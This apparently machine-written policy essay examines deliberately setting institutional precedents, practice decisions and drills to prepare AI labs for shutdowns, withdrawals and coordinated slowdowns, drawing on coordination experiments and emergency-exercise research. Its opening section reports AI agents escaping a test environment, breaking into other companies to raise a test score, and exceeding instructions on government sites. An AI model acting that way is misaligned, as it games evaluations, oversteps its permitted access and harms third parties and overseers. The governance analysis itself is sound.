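# Deliberately creating institutional precedents as a strategy for future AI crises

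## What does it mean to set an institutional precedent on purpose?

Setting an institutional precedent on purpose means making a small but real decision in ordinary times, partly to make a more serious decision of the same kind easier later. In AI governance, the idea applies to emergencies in which someone has to stop training a model, withdraw a model from users or agree with competitors to slow down, perhaps within days. The reasoning is that people usually do a hard thing better the second time. It is less clear whether institutions do too, and whether a small first decision helps much with a large second one.

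Interest in deliberately setting precedents comes partly from a gap in existing policy. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that institutions put most of their effort into preventing AI accidents, for instance by limiting computing power or testing models before release, and give little attention to what they would do after one. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney favours moves that keep options open and hold up well on many timelines, because nobody knows how fast AI will advance.

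### The decisions at stake

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When something goes wrong, a lab may have to halt training, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. OpenAI has already done so. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the breach forced a pause in training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. In September it paused again, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone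 beyond their instructions. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company expects to have to "hit pause" in future too.

Withdrawing a model after release is harder in one respect, because customers already depend on it. If the lab has published the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, other people have copies that no one can recall.

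A lab may also have to warn its rivals or the state. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Governments need that information to respond together to a threat.

Another proposal is a joint slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework for restraining AI development. The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone. Axios described a prisoner's dilemma in which all may be safer if all slow down, but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also judged that a pause by one lab would accomplish little. According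 to Anthropic, a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). Some officials reject the idea outright. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### Precedent, norm, routine, legitimacy

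A precedent is an earlier decision that people treat as a reason to decide a later, similar case the same way. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it made a decision about one model. Whether that decision set a precedent depends on whether other developers later treated it as a reason to release their own models in stages.

A norm is a shared expectation of how members of a group should act, which the group upholds through approval and criticism. Drivers who let an ambulance through are following a norm as well as a law, and they would glare at anyone who blocked the road. An organisational routine, often called muscle memory, is a procedure that an organisation can carry out without having to work it out again. Hospital wards use one to hand patients over from the night shift to the day shift. An institution has legitimacy when the people affected by its decisions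 believe it has the right to make them, even when they dislike the result. A footballer who thinks the referee is wrong to send him off, but still leaves the pitch, accepts the referee's right to decide.

A lab might have an excellent routine for shutting down a model but no legitimacy with the hospitals and banks that rely on it. Who has the right to decide is already an open question in AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared two statements from the same week in June. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and promised to help build the systems for it. OpenAI took a different position on authority, saying that democratic governments should determine the rules, "not private companies acting alone".

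### Three tools and one invented case

A drill, such as a fire drill, rehearses a crisis response without any real decision taking effect. In a tabletop exercise, decision makers talk through an invented crisis together, which can help them trace its second- and third-order effects, as the Crisis Response Journal explains. A practice decision is a real decision with modest consequences that an institution makes partly to prepare for a more serious decision of the same kind later. A binding rule is a requirement in a law, a licence or an enforceable contract, and it removes the choice of whether to act.

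Suppose a lab learns that its main model will guide any persistent user through an attack on hospital computers, and that the problem can't be fixed quickly. The model has to be offline within 24 hours. Someone must have the authority to order the shutdown. Engineers must move millions of users to an older model, the cloud companies that resell access must switch off their copies, and the lab must tell customers, officials and the press what has happened.

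Suppose the lab's executives prepared by spending an afternoon on a drill, working through an invented version of this problem. They discovered that nobody could sign the order while the chief executive was on a flight, and that their list of contacts at the cloud companies was two years old. They fixed both problems without any customer noticing. The head of sales readily agreed to give up revenue in the drill, but the executives didn't learn how she would behave if the revenue were real.

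In the version with a practice decision, the lab found a lesser fault that spring in a minor model with twenty thousand users. It could have patched the fault over a fortnight, but it withdrew the model within a day, explained why in public and announced that it would do the same again. Some customers complained and a few left. One cloud company's copy stayed online for nine hours because a contract required written notice. By the Tuesday in question, the engineers have withdrawn a model before, the contract has a new clause, customers have experienced the policy and rivals know how the lab behaves. But giving up twenty thousand users is weak evidence that the lab would be willing to give up twenty million.

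With a binding rule, a statute requires every lab to take a model offline within 24 hours of such a finding, and a regulator can impose a ruinous fine. The head of sales can no longer argue against complying. Competitors have the same duty, so the lab falls less far behind them when it complies. The dispute is now over whether the statute covers the finding, since its drafters may never have thought of hospitals. A lab can also have a legal duty to act within a day and still be unable to, because the statute doesn't keep anyone's list of contacts up to date.

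Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a plain drill, a series of exercises that RAND's European arm developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. In each of three sessions, fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members in a cybersecurity crisis in which criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing. In the second round, the organisers added a rival model with the same abilities, open weights and few safety constraints, and the officials lost the leverage they had in the first round.

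Other measures are harder to classify. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The wait has real effects, but it is a practice decision because the company imposed it on itself and could lift it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes the company's voluntary actions in much the same way, as "first steps" towards a framework that he wants legislators to enact. The accord that six AI firms signed with President Trump in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Such a promise is not yet practice, and would become so when a board acted on an audit finding even though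 doing so set the company back.

OpenAI's two pauses fall outside the definition for another reason. The company was responding to existing incidents, and the stakes were not obviously modest. The pauses may still become precedents, since many precedents are unintended. The Chatham House paper recommends a different approach, in which diplomats draft treaties in calm times and set them aside until needed, and emergency powers take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. These dormant binding rules save drafting time, but no one has yet had to follow them.

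### What practice decisions should achieve, and how one could tell

Advocates can claim that practice decisions build skill, shared expectations and legitimacy. Each claim rests on different evidence, and an institution could easily gain one of these benefits without the others.

Skill is the most straightforward of these. People who have withdrawn a model once know whom to call. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that crises rarely create new governance mechanisms and more often activate existing ones, so an institution will mostly have to use what it already has. General competence may be a poor substitute for this experience. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* describes high reliability as a particular kind of culture, worth the investment where a single failure could be catastrophic, and distinguishes it from the broad trustworthiness of a well-run organisation.

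Good evidence that practice builds skill would show that institutions with real practice respond faster, or with fewer errors, in a later and more serious case than similar institutions without it. Someone other than the participants should measure this, because people may feel better prepared after an exercise without being so. The claim would be weaker if the gains appeared only when the later case closely resembled the practised one, or if they vanished once the staff who had practised moved on. It would be weaker still if practice did harm by leading people to follow the procedure they knew in a situation that called for a different one.

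A precedent also shapes what people outside the institution expect. If a lab has withdrawn a model over a certain kind of fault, its rivals, customers and regulators can expect it to do so again and plan accordingly, and they may start to expect the same of other labs. Amodei describes one way this could spread. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits who choose the company for that reason tell the firms they turned down, and those firms take an interest. He says this happens "almost without fail", though he is describing his own company's strategy and his evidence is his own recollection. He also notes that Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and that the White House accord then called for similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his account, but it fits equally well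 with a summer of alarming incidents pushing the company and the White House in the same direction.

So imitation alone is not enough to confirm the claim. Rivals would confirm it by adopting the practice even when it put them at a disadvantage, without being legally required to, and citing the earlier decision as their reason. Criticism of those who depart from the practice would also suggest that a norm exists. If rivals follow it only when doing so brings no disadvantage, or drop it when competition tightens, the expectation was too weak to matter in a crisis. A joint slowdown also depends on verification, which is difficult because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Anthropic put it in the statement that Quartz reported. One lab cannot establish verification by itself, since pausing alone gives nobody practice in checking on a rival.

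Legitimacy is best judged by how the people who lose from a decision respond, since they have the strongest reasons to dispute it. They include customers who lose a service, investors who lose money and developers who must wait. Small precedents build legitimacy if these people accept the institution's right to decide even when they object to the outcome, and accept it more readily in a grave case because they saw the institution decide small ones fairly. Compliance alone proves little, since people also comply out of fear or because resistance is not worth the trouble. If people accept only the decisions they like, the institution has no legitimacy to carry forward. If every intervention leaves a larger and better organised opposition, setting precedents makes things worse.

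Approval in the abstract is no substitute for this test. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for labs to halt work together when evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development in that case. Those experts endorsed a principle when doing so required no sacrifice from them.

### Why success is hard to prove

Serious crises are rare, so it is hard to test statistically whether practice on small decisions helps institutions handle them. Suppose practice raises the chance of handling a crisis well from 50% to 70%, which would be a large improvement. A researcher would need about 93 crises with practice and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, using the standard formula for comparing two proportions. No field of governance has had nearly that many comparable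 emergencies, and AI has had only a few. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* draws on three crises from other fields: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It concludes that attempts to build institutions and monitoring from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail. This is plausible, but three cases that differ in almost everything are too few to estimate how likely failure is.

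Survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by the cases that lasted, distorts even this small record. The Chatham House paper cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down a class of refrigerant gases called hydrofluorocarbons. An American-led draft had been ready for years, so governments could move quickly once there was enough political support. The same passage mentions that similar drafts lie in government offices all over the world, though most readers could not name one. If a hundred governments each prepare a draft and five prove useful, a historian who studies only those five will find careful preparation every time and may conclude that preparation works, without ever considering the other ninety-five. The same bias affects small decisions, because people cite the ones that led to something larger and forget the rest.

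Even with a complete record, it would be hard to tell whether practice helped, because institutions that practise are probably better run to begin with and might have coped anyway. It is also hard to prove that a decision was necessary if it prevented the disaster. If the lab in the invented case takes its model offline by Wednesday morning and no hospital is attacked, its critics can say that none ever would have been.

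Researchers can reduce these problems by listing small decisions when institutions make them, writing down what they expect each to lead to, and following all of them, including the ones that come to nothing. They can also study smaller emergencies, which happen often enough to be counted, and run experiments that randomly assign some groups to practise and others not to. Random assignment addresses the worry that better-run groups choose to practise. The weakness of these experiments is their low stakes, since a laboratory volunteer who makes the wrong choice loses only a few dollars.

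## Why would a small decision now change a large one later?

When a lab withdraws a minor model, most of the effects end within weeks, as customers move to another model and staff return to other work. The withdrawal can help in a more serious case years later only if something lasts, such as a skill, an expectation, a change in costs or a belief about who may decide. Each of these lasts for a different reason.

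### What an early decision leaves behind

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm preserves its routines largely by using them. The skill a lab gains from withdrawing one model will therefore fade if years pass before the next withdrawal. The skill is also narrow, since moving a minor model's users to an older model doesn't show engineers whether the servers could handle everyone who uses the main model.

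Expectations can last because people use the past to guess what others will do. A focal point is an option that people pick because each expects the others to pick it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a plan and could not communicate. Nearly all chose noon, and most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, whose only advantage was that each person expected the other to think of it.

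A past decision can stand out in the same way. *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who described precedent as the "conspicuous uniqueness of an equilibrium because we reached it last time". An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone. If six labs discover the same danger at the same time, they could pause training, restrict access, publish a warning or wait for the government. If they all paused training for two weeks over a lesser danger the year before, another two-week pause is the obvious choice. But this works only if each lab wants to match the others. A lab that does best by continuing while its rivals pause can use the same precedent to predict when they will pause.

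Path dependence is the way early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. In a 2000 article on increasing returns in politics, the political scientist Paul Pierson traced it to the investment needed to set up an arrangement, the skill people acquire in using it, the advantage of doing what others do, and the tendency to back whatever seems likely to win. He illustrated it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the expected long-run share of red rises from a half to two thirds. After a hundred draws, if the urn is evenly split, drawing another red ball raises the expected share by only about half a percentage point.

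A lab's first contract with a shutdown clause can influence later contracts because lawyers copy the clause into the next one. Copying would preserve a bad clause just as well as a good one. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway applied the same reasoning to courts, where judges follow earlier rulings, so the order in which cases arrive can affect the rule that emerges.

Fair treatment may build legitimacy. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, many of whom had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and spoke to about half of them again a year later. Their views of the authorities were more closely related to whether they thought the procedure was fair than to whether they got the result they wanted. They cared about having a chance to give their side, even-handedness and courtesy. A lab that hears its customers' objections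 before withdrawing a minor model might therefore gain some authority, even with customers who are worse off as a result. Tyler's evidence comes from interviews, though, and the Chicago police and courts already had legal authority. A company deciding when to switch off its own product also has a financial interest in the decision, so customers have more reason to doubt that it is even-handed.

### How much confidence does restraint require?

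Expectations matter most where a lab's best choice depends on what its rivals do. In a simple model, several labs each choose whether to hold back, for example by pausing a training run, or proceed. If all of them hold back, each gains h, the value of avoiding the danger. A lab that holds back while another proceeds loses l, because it falls behind and the danger remains. A lab that proceeds gets 0.

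Let p be the lab's estimate of the chance that all the others will hold back. Holding back is worth p × h − (1 − p) × l on average, which is positive when p is greater than l / (h + l).

In a minor case, where the possible gain h is 2 and the possible loss l is 1, the lab needs a confidence of more than one third. In a grave case, where h is 20 and l is 60, it needs more than three quarters. The threshold rises because the possible loss has grown sixtyfold and the possible gain only tenfold. It would have stayed the same if both had grown by the same factor.

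Now suppose every lab starts with a confidence of 0.4. If that confidence doesn't change, they all hold back in the minor case but proceed in the grave one, although each would be better off if all stopped. If their restraint in the minor case raises confidence to 0.8, they hold back in the grave case too. The labs start out confident enough to make the small decision but not the large one, and making the small one changes their confidence before they face the large one.

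So far a lab has gained nothing by proceeding alone. Suppose it instead gains t when all the others hold back, perhaps by taking their customers. The threshold becomes l / (h + l − t). With t at 10 it is about 0.86, so a confidence of 0.8 is no longer enough for a lab to hold back. Once t reaches 20, a lab earns at least as much by proceeding alone as by holding back with everyone else, so no belief about its rivals gives it a reason to hold back. When t is greater than h, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

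| Case | h | l | t | Confidence needed | Advantage of holding back at p = 0.4 | Advantage at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 | 1 | 0 | above 0.33 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Grave | 20 | 60 | 0 | above 0.75 | −28 | +4 |
| Grave, with a gain from proceeding alone | 20 | 60 | 10 | above 0.86 | −32 | −4 |
| Grave, with a larger such gain | 20 | 60 | 20 | none is enough | −36 | −12 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A precedent can help labs that would like to stop together but don't trust each other to do it. If each lab would rather be the only one still training, a precedent can't help, and someone has to reduce t, for instance with a fine.

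The number of rivals also matters, because p is the chance that all of them hold back. If a lab has five rivals who decide independently, a p of 0.4 means it thinks each is about 83% likely to hold back. To raise p to 0.8, the precedent has to raise that estimate to about 96% for each rival. If a sixth rival then appears with a 50% chance of holding back, p falls back to 0.4.

### Why cheap restraint proves little

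One assumption of the model is that a small decision can double the labs' confidence. Whether it can depends on what observers learn from seeing a rival hold back. In a simple case, there is one rival, which is either reliable and always holds back when it should, or opportunistic and holds back only when that suits it. An observer starts out thinking both types are equally likely.

If holding back requires so little sacrifice that opportunists do it 90% of the time, an observer learns almost nothing from seeing it. Of 200 rivals split evenly between the two types, all 100 reliable ones and 90 opportunists would hold back, so the chance that a rival who holds back is reliable rises only from 0.5 to 100/190, or 0.53. If the sacrifice is large enough that opportunists hold back only 20% of the time, the chance rises to 100/120, or 0.83. A single decision can raise an observer's estimate that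 a rival is reliable from 0.4 to 0.8 only if an opportunist would make it no more than one time in six.

Repeating a small sacrifice is a poor substitute for making a large one. It would take about fifteen small sacrifices to provide as much evidence of good character, and only if an opportunist decided afresh each time. An opportunist with a plan would hold back all fifteen times and proceed on the sixteenth, when the prize was large. Small sacrifices are better for identifying unreliable rivals, since a lab's refusal to accept even a trivial loss is good evidence that it is unreliable. By the same logic, Anthropic's 14-day wait is good evidence of its character only if a less scrupulous company would have refused to wait.

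Andreoni and Samuelson tested this problem in *Building rational cooperation* (2006) with 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 matches, each with a different partner. A match consisted of two prisoner's dilemmas in a row, and in each, a player could either take a sum or give the partner three times as much. The experimenters kept the total stakes of a match constant but varied the share in the first game.

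When the first game carried a tenth of the stakes and the second carried the rest, students cooperated in 78% of their choices in the first game and 8% in the second. Even if every student who cooperated in the second game had also cooperated in the first, only about one in ten of those who cooperated in the first did so again. Seeing a partner cooperate in the first game could therefore raise the estimated chance of their cooperating in the second from 8% to about 10% at most. With equal stakes, the rates were 42% and 14%, so a first move could be much more informative.

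Andreoni and Samuelson found that players still benefited from starting small, and that they did best overall when the second game was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. The increase in stakes from a minor model to a frontier model is far larger.

### Groups fail through doubt as well as greed

Restraint can collapse even when nobody gains by betraying the others, as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In their game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Everyone's earnings rise with the lowest number picked, but each player loses money for going above it. If all pick 7, each earns $1.30. If all pick 1, each earns $0.70. Someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 earns only $0.10. Economists call this a weak-link game because one cautious player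 can lower everyone's earnings. If players can pick only 7 or 1, the game matches the model above, with a threshold of 0.5 and no temptation to proceed alone.

In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, at least one member chose 1, the lowest option, in every round from the fourth on. Pairs did far better. Twelve of the 14 pairs had settled on 7 by the seventh round, though only one had started there, so the others built up their confidence by playing.

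*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combined these results with those of later experiments on similar games. By the fifth round, 86% of pairs had a lowest choice of 7, compared with 18% of groups of three. Six companies signed the White House accord, and none of the ten groups of that size had a lowest choice above 3. In eight of those groups, the lowest choice was 1.

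Weber then tried to grow large groups that could coordinate. In all five groups that had twelve students from the start, the lowest choice fell to 1. Nine other groups began as a pair and grew to twelve, almost always by one person at a time, and each newcomer could see the lowest choice from every earlier round. When these groups reached twelve members, the lowest choice was still 7 in three of them, had fallen to 1 in another three, and was 3, 4 and 5 in the rest. In three further groups, newcomers joined without seeing the record, and the lowest choice in all three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

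This is the closest laboratory match to a new company entering a field where older ones have an established practice. It suggests that a precedent sometimes works if newcomers can see it and is of little use otherwise. The samples are small. With each group counted as one observation, the advantage of the informed groups over those that started large had a one-sided p-value of about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

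Weber also describes a group that formed the wrong precedent. Its lowest choice dropped by one as new people joined, and several members came to expect the drop and lowered their choices in advance. Labs could similarly learn to expect pauses to end early if several in a row each ended a little sooner than planned. In a related experiment, four participants controlled how fast their own groups grew, and all four added people too fast at first. Two started again, added people more slowly, and reached twelve members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

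Groups may do better still if they can choose their members. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let participants leave groups and let groups merge, and large, well-coordinated groups emerged in most of their experimental communities. AI labs could copy this by starting a pact among those willing to join and admitting others later. But a lab outside the pact could still harm its members by continuing to train a model they consider dangerous, whereas participants who left a group in the experiment could no longer harm it.

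### Gradual steps and sudden jumps

Advocates of practice decisions rely on small-stakes decisions influencing later, large-stakes ones. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *One Step at a Time*. They recruited 256 people in Beijing, mostly students, and put them in groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 points and chose whether to give a set number of them, the stake, to the group. If all four gave, each got back double the stake. If anyone refused, those who had given lost their stake. Members learned only whether all four had given, and they did not know what later stakes would be.

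Some groups played all twelve rounds at the top stake of 14 points. Others played six rounds at 2 points and then jumped to 14. In a third set, the stake rose by 2 points a round until it reached 14 in the seventh. All the groups played the last six rounds at 14 points.

In the seventh round, 67% of the groups whose stakes had risen gradually succeeded, compared with 33% of those whose stakes had jumped and 17% of those that had started with high stakes. In the last round, the figures were 61%, 33% and 17%. Over all six high-stake rounds, the gradual groups did clearly better than those that started with high stakes, and their lead over the groups whose stakes had jumped was close to statistically significant (p = 0.06).

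The groups that jumped straight from a low stake to a high one are the nearest equivalent to a lab that practises on trivial cases and then faces a grave one. About 70% of them were succeeding at the low stake. When the stake rose sevenfold in one step, the share of members who gave fell by only 15 percentage points, but the success rate halved because a single refusal made a group fail. Ye and colleagues found no statistically significant difference at high stakes between these groups and groups with no practice.

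At every stake, a player can gain as much as they can lose, so the confidence needed to give is always 0.5. On the model above, a player should therefore be as willing to give 14 points as 2. Yet more than 90% of players gave in the first round when the stake was 2 points, and only about 60% when it was 14. Players evidently expected others to be less willing to give as the stakes rose, and they were right. In a real crisis, the confidence needed would probably be higher and people's expectations of others lower.

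Groups that failed also tended to keep failing, and succeeded in the following round less than 20% of the time. A practice decision that goes wrong in public may therefore leave labs worse off than if they had never tried.

The experimenters then mixed everyone into new groups at the highest stake. In the first round, 86% of those whose stakes had risen gradually gave, compared with 74% of the others. The difference had disappeared by the second round, once they found that their new partners did not always give. Their confidence had depended on the particular people they had played with before.

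### When the incentives change

In these experiments the large decision had the same structure as the small one, but a serious AI case may be different. Labs might easily agree to withdraw minor models, then find that when a frontier model is at stake, whoever stays in the market takes everything, which means that t has risen above h in the formal model.

Camerer and Knez created this change in the laboratory. They had 24 students play five rounds of the weak-link game in pairs, and by the second round every pair had settled on 7. The same pairs then played a prisoner's dilemma, again with numbers from 1 to 7. Two players who both chose 7 earned $2.10 each, and two who both chose 1 earned $1.50 each. A player who chose 1 against a partner's 7 earned $2.70 and left the partner with $0.90. Measured against the payoff when both choose 1, h is 60 cents and t is $1.20, so in a single round a selfish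 player would have no reason to choose 7, whatever they believed about their partner.

Of the 24 students who played the weak-link game before the dilemma, 17 (71%) began the dilemma by choosing 7, and 20 guessed that their partner would too. Among 20 students who played the dilemma twice without the weak-link game, 15% opened with 7 the first time and 30% the second. The precedent from the weak-link game carried over to the dilemma, even though following it there went against the students' interests. By the fifth round, however, only nine of the 24 were still choosing 7.

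This fading matters more for a slowdown than for taking a model offline for a day. A one-day shutdown depends mostly on the first move, when the precedent was strong. A slowdown has to last for months, while every lab watches for signs that another has resumed.

The effect also depended on how the choices looked. Another 22 students went from the weak-link game to a dilemma with options numbered 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 7. Half first chose the most cooperative option, compared with 29% and 42% in the groups that played only the dilemma, but the difference was not statistically significant. Camerer and Knez suggest that trust-building exercises may be less useful the more they differ from office life, though they say they are not very confident of this. If they are right, practice at delaying a product launch would probably not help a lab much when it has to halt a training run.

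The precedent also carried over to groups of three. The experimenters added a third player who knew the history to each of four successful pairs, and all four trios kept choosing 7 in every round of the weak-link game. Nine of the twelve players then chose 7 in the first round of a three-person dilemma, but only three did by the fifth. In *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition*, Myung (2009) also found that groups that coordinated better went on to cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma.

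Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, found much less carry-over. Their 140 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh played in groups of ten, paired anonymously and at random within the group each round. Two players who cooperated earned 20 cents each, two who refused earned 10 cents each, and one who cooperated alone earned nothing. The experimenters changed only the payment to a player who refused while the partner cooperated. At 10 or 15 cents, the players had a common interest in cooperating, and at 25 or 30 cents they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

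In three groups that began with this payment at 10 cents, 99% of choices were cooperative. When it rose to 30 cents, 40% of players cooperated in the first round, but cooperation averaged only 7% over that stage. When it went back to 10 cents, cooperation returned to 100%. A smaller change, from 15 to 25 cents and back, moved cooperation from 68% to 5% and back to 67%. Duffy and Fehr conclude that payoffs determined behaviour and that history had little effect.

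The result is partly encouraging, because bad precedents did not last either. In groups that started with the 30-cent dilemma, 11% of choices were cooperative, and this rose to 99% as soon as the temptation went away. Early refusal to cooperate seemed to carry over in only one group, under the smaller change.

Fixed partners probably explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Camerer and Knez's students played with the same person throughout, while Duffy and Fehr's played with a new stranger each round. Frontier labs are few and know one another well, so in this respect they are more like the fixed pairs. But cooperation fell in both experiments once the players could profit from betrayal. The evidence is therefore much better that precedents can help willing labs trust one another than that they can restrain labs with a strong reason to defect.

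### Five cents at risk

The highest stake in the Beijing experiment was worth about five US cents, and participants took home around three dollars each. Nobody knows whether raising the stakes gradually would also work if the last step put a company's survival at risk. Even the effect of ordinary changes in payoff is uncertain. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 1,993 participants for *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* because they considered existing knowledge of this effect incomplete.

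The students also decided for themselves, within an hour or two of the precedent. At a lab, the executives who made the small decision may have left before the large one has to be made, and their successors will answer to a board and investors who had no part in the first decision. Weber's newcomers come closest to inheriting a precedent, but they joined groups whose original members were still playing.

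The experiments may make the strategy look less promising than it is, for two reasons. First, the players generally could not talk, whereas labs can negotiate and make public promises. Earlier research that Camerer and Knez review found that promises made before play raise cooperation considerably. Second, labs can choose practice decisions that matter to them, which the experimenters never offered their volunteers.

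The experimenters made things easier in other ways. They announced each result truthfully and at once, while a lab can train a model in secret for months. They also told every player exactly what each outcome was worth, while labs in a real emergency may disagree about whether there is any danger. For a lab that thinks the alarm is false, h is 0 and the threshold is 1, so it would proceed even if it were certain that all its rivals would stop.

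## Do drills improve the response to real crises?

Hospitals, police forces and governments have rehearsed emergencies for decades, and some have later faced one much like the emergency they rehearsed. For an AI lab, a drill is an easier alternative to a practice decision. If a tabletop drill lasting an afternoon prepares people well, a lab has little reason to withdraw a working model for practice. But if drills often fail to prepare people, practice decisions may fail for some of the same reasons.

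### What researchers have measured

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed 86 studies, three quarters of them American, of exercises for health workers. After an exercise, participants usually knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. For their organisations, the most common result was a list of gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at effects on everyday work or on the response to a real emergency, and the reviewers could not tell whether the gains lasted.

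Trainers often sort this kind of evidence on a four-level scale named after Donald Kirkpatrick. From lowest to highest, the levels are how participants react to the training, what they learn, how they behave on the job, and the results, which in medicine means what happens to patients. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, applied the scale to the most realistic kind of exercise, in which several organisations send out staff and equipment to treat people playing casualties. They screened 5,488 articles and found 20 suitable studies, all observational.

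Fifteen of the 20 measured learning, for instance by checking whether staff sorted casualties correctly. Seven asked participants how they felt about the exercise. Only one measured performance in a real event, a school shooting in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, six months after the exercise.

Newer work has not closed the gap. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023) concludes that nobody knows whether the usual ways of assessing exercises are effective. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that cheap simulations can teach staff many of the same things as full-scale exercises. But their comparison measures what staff learn, which is still two levels below what happens to patients.

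Cybersecurity, the field closest to AI, has similar evidence. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues ran 25 exercises for 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates, and drew their lessons from questionnaires and discussions among instructors (*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, 2026). Their software also records how long each team takes to reach each step, which could at least show whether teams get faster with practice. They also noticed that designers who didn't find out what trainees needed tended to build exercises around their own interests.

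### Two sets of exercises before one bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at the Manchester Arena. Two months earlier, health workers in the city had taken part in two exercises. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated, in real time, a bomb and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Both used a new plan that fixed in advance how many patients each hospital would take.

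Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all in Manchester, who had responded to terrorist attacks. The 36 who had been to an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not. The two groups did not differ significantly on the 17 other measures, which included how well people thought they had performed and whether their role had been clear. With groups this small, the survey would often miss a true difference of less than about half a point on its scale, so the exercises may still have helped. But the participants were rating themselves, so the survey could not have settled whether exercises improve the response.

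The 21 interviews are more informative because people described specific things they did differently. The plan for distributing patients among hospitals was still a draft on the night of the bombing, but managers used it because the hospitals had seemed able to cope during the Socrates exercise. Ambulance controllers didn't have to call hospitals to ask which had room. Staff had also found problems with the blood supply during the exercise and fixed them in the weeks before the bombing. One responder had learned to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went in first.

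Of those who attended Socrates, 86% said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% of those who attended the tabletop exercise. Memory may explain some of the benefit. One person panicked for a couple of minutes, found the card listing what to do and then "worked like clockwork", but wasn't sure the response would have gone so well six months after the exercise.

The researchers call their findings strong objective evidence, but that description is too strong for a study of volunteers reporting on themselves. Several of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped run the exercises. Still, people used a draft plan and fixed a blood supply problem, which is better evidence than feelings of confidence.

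The police had practised too, but their response went much worse. The public inquiry counted more than 100 relevant exercises by Greater Manchester Police in the two years before the attack. In one of them, Winchester Accord, the force rehearsed an attack on a shopping centre in May 2016, and the force duty officer, who runs the first stage of the police response, was overwhelmed by the number of tasks. The inquiry's chair called this a "significant missed opportunity" to plan for a similar attack, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. An official from the police inspectorate also warned an assistant chief constable about the problem in 2016.

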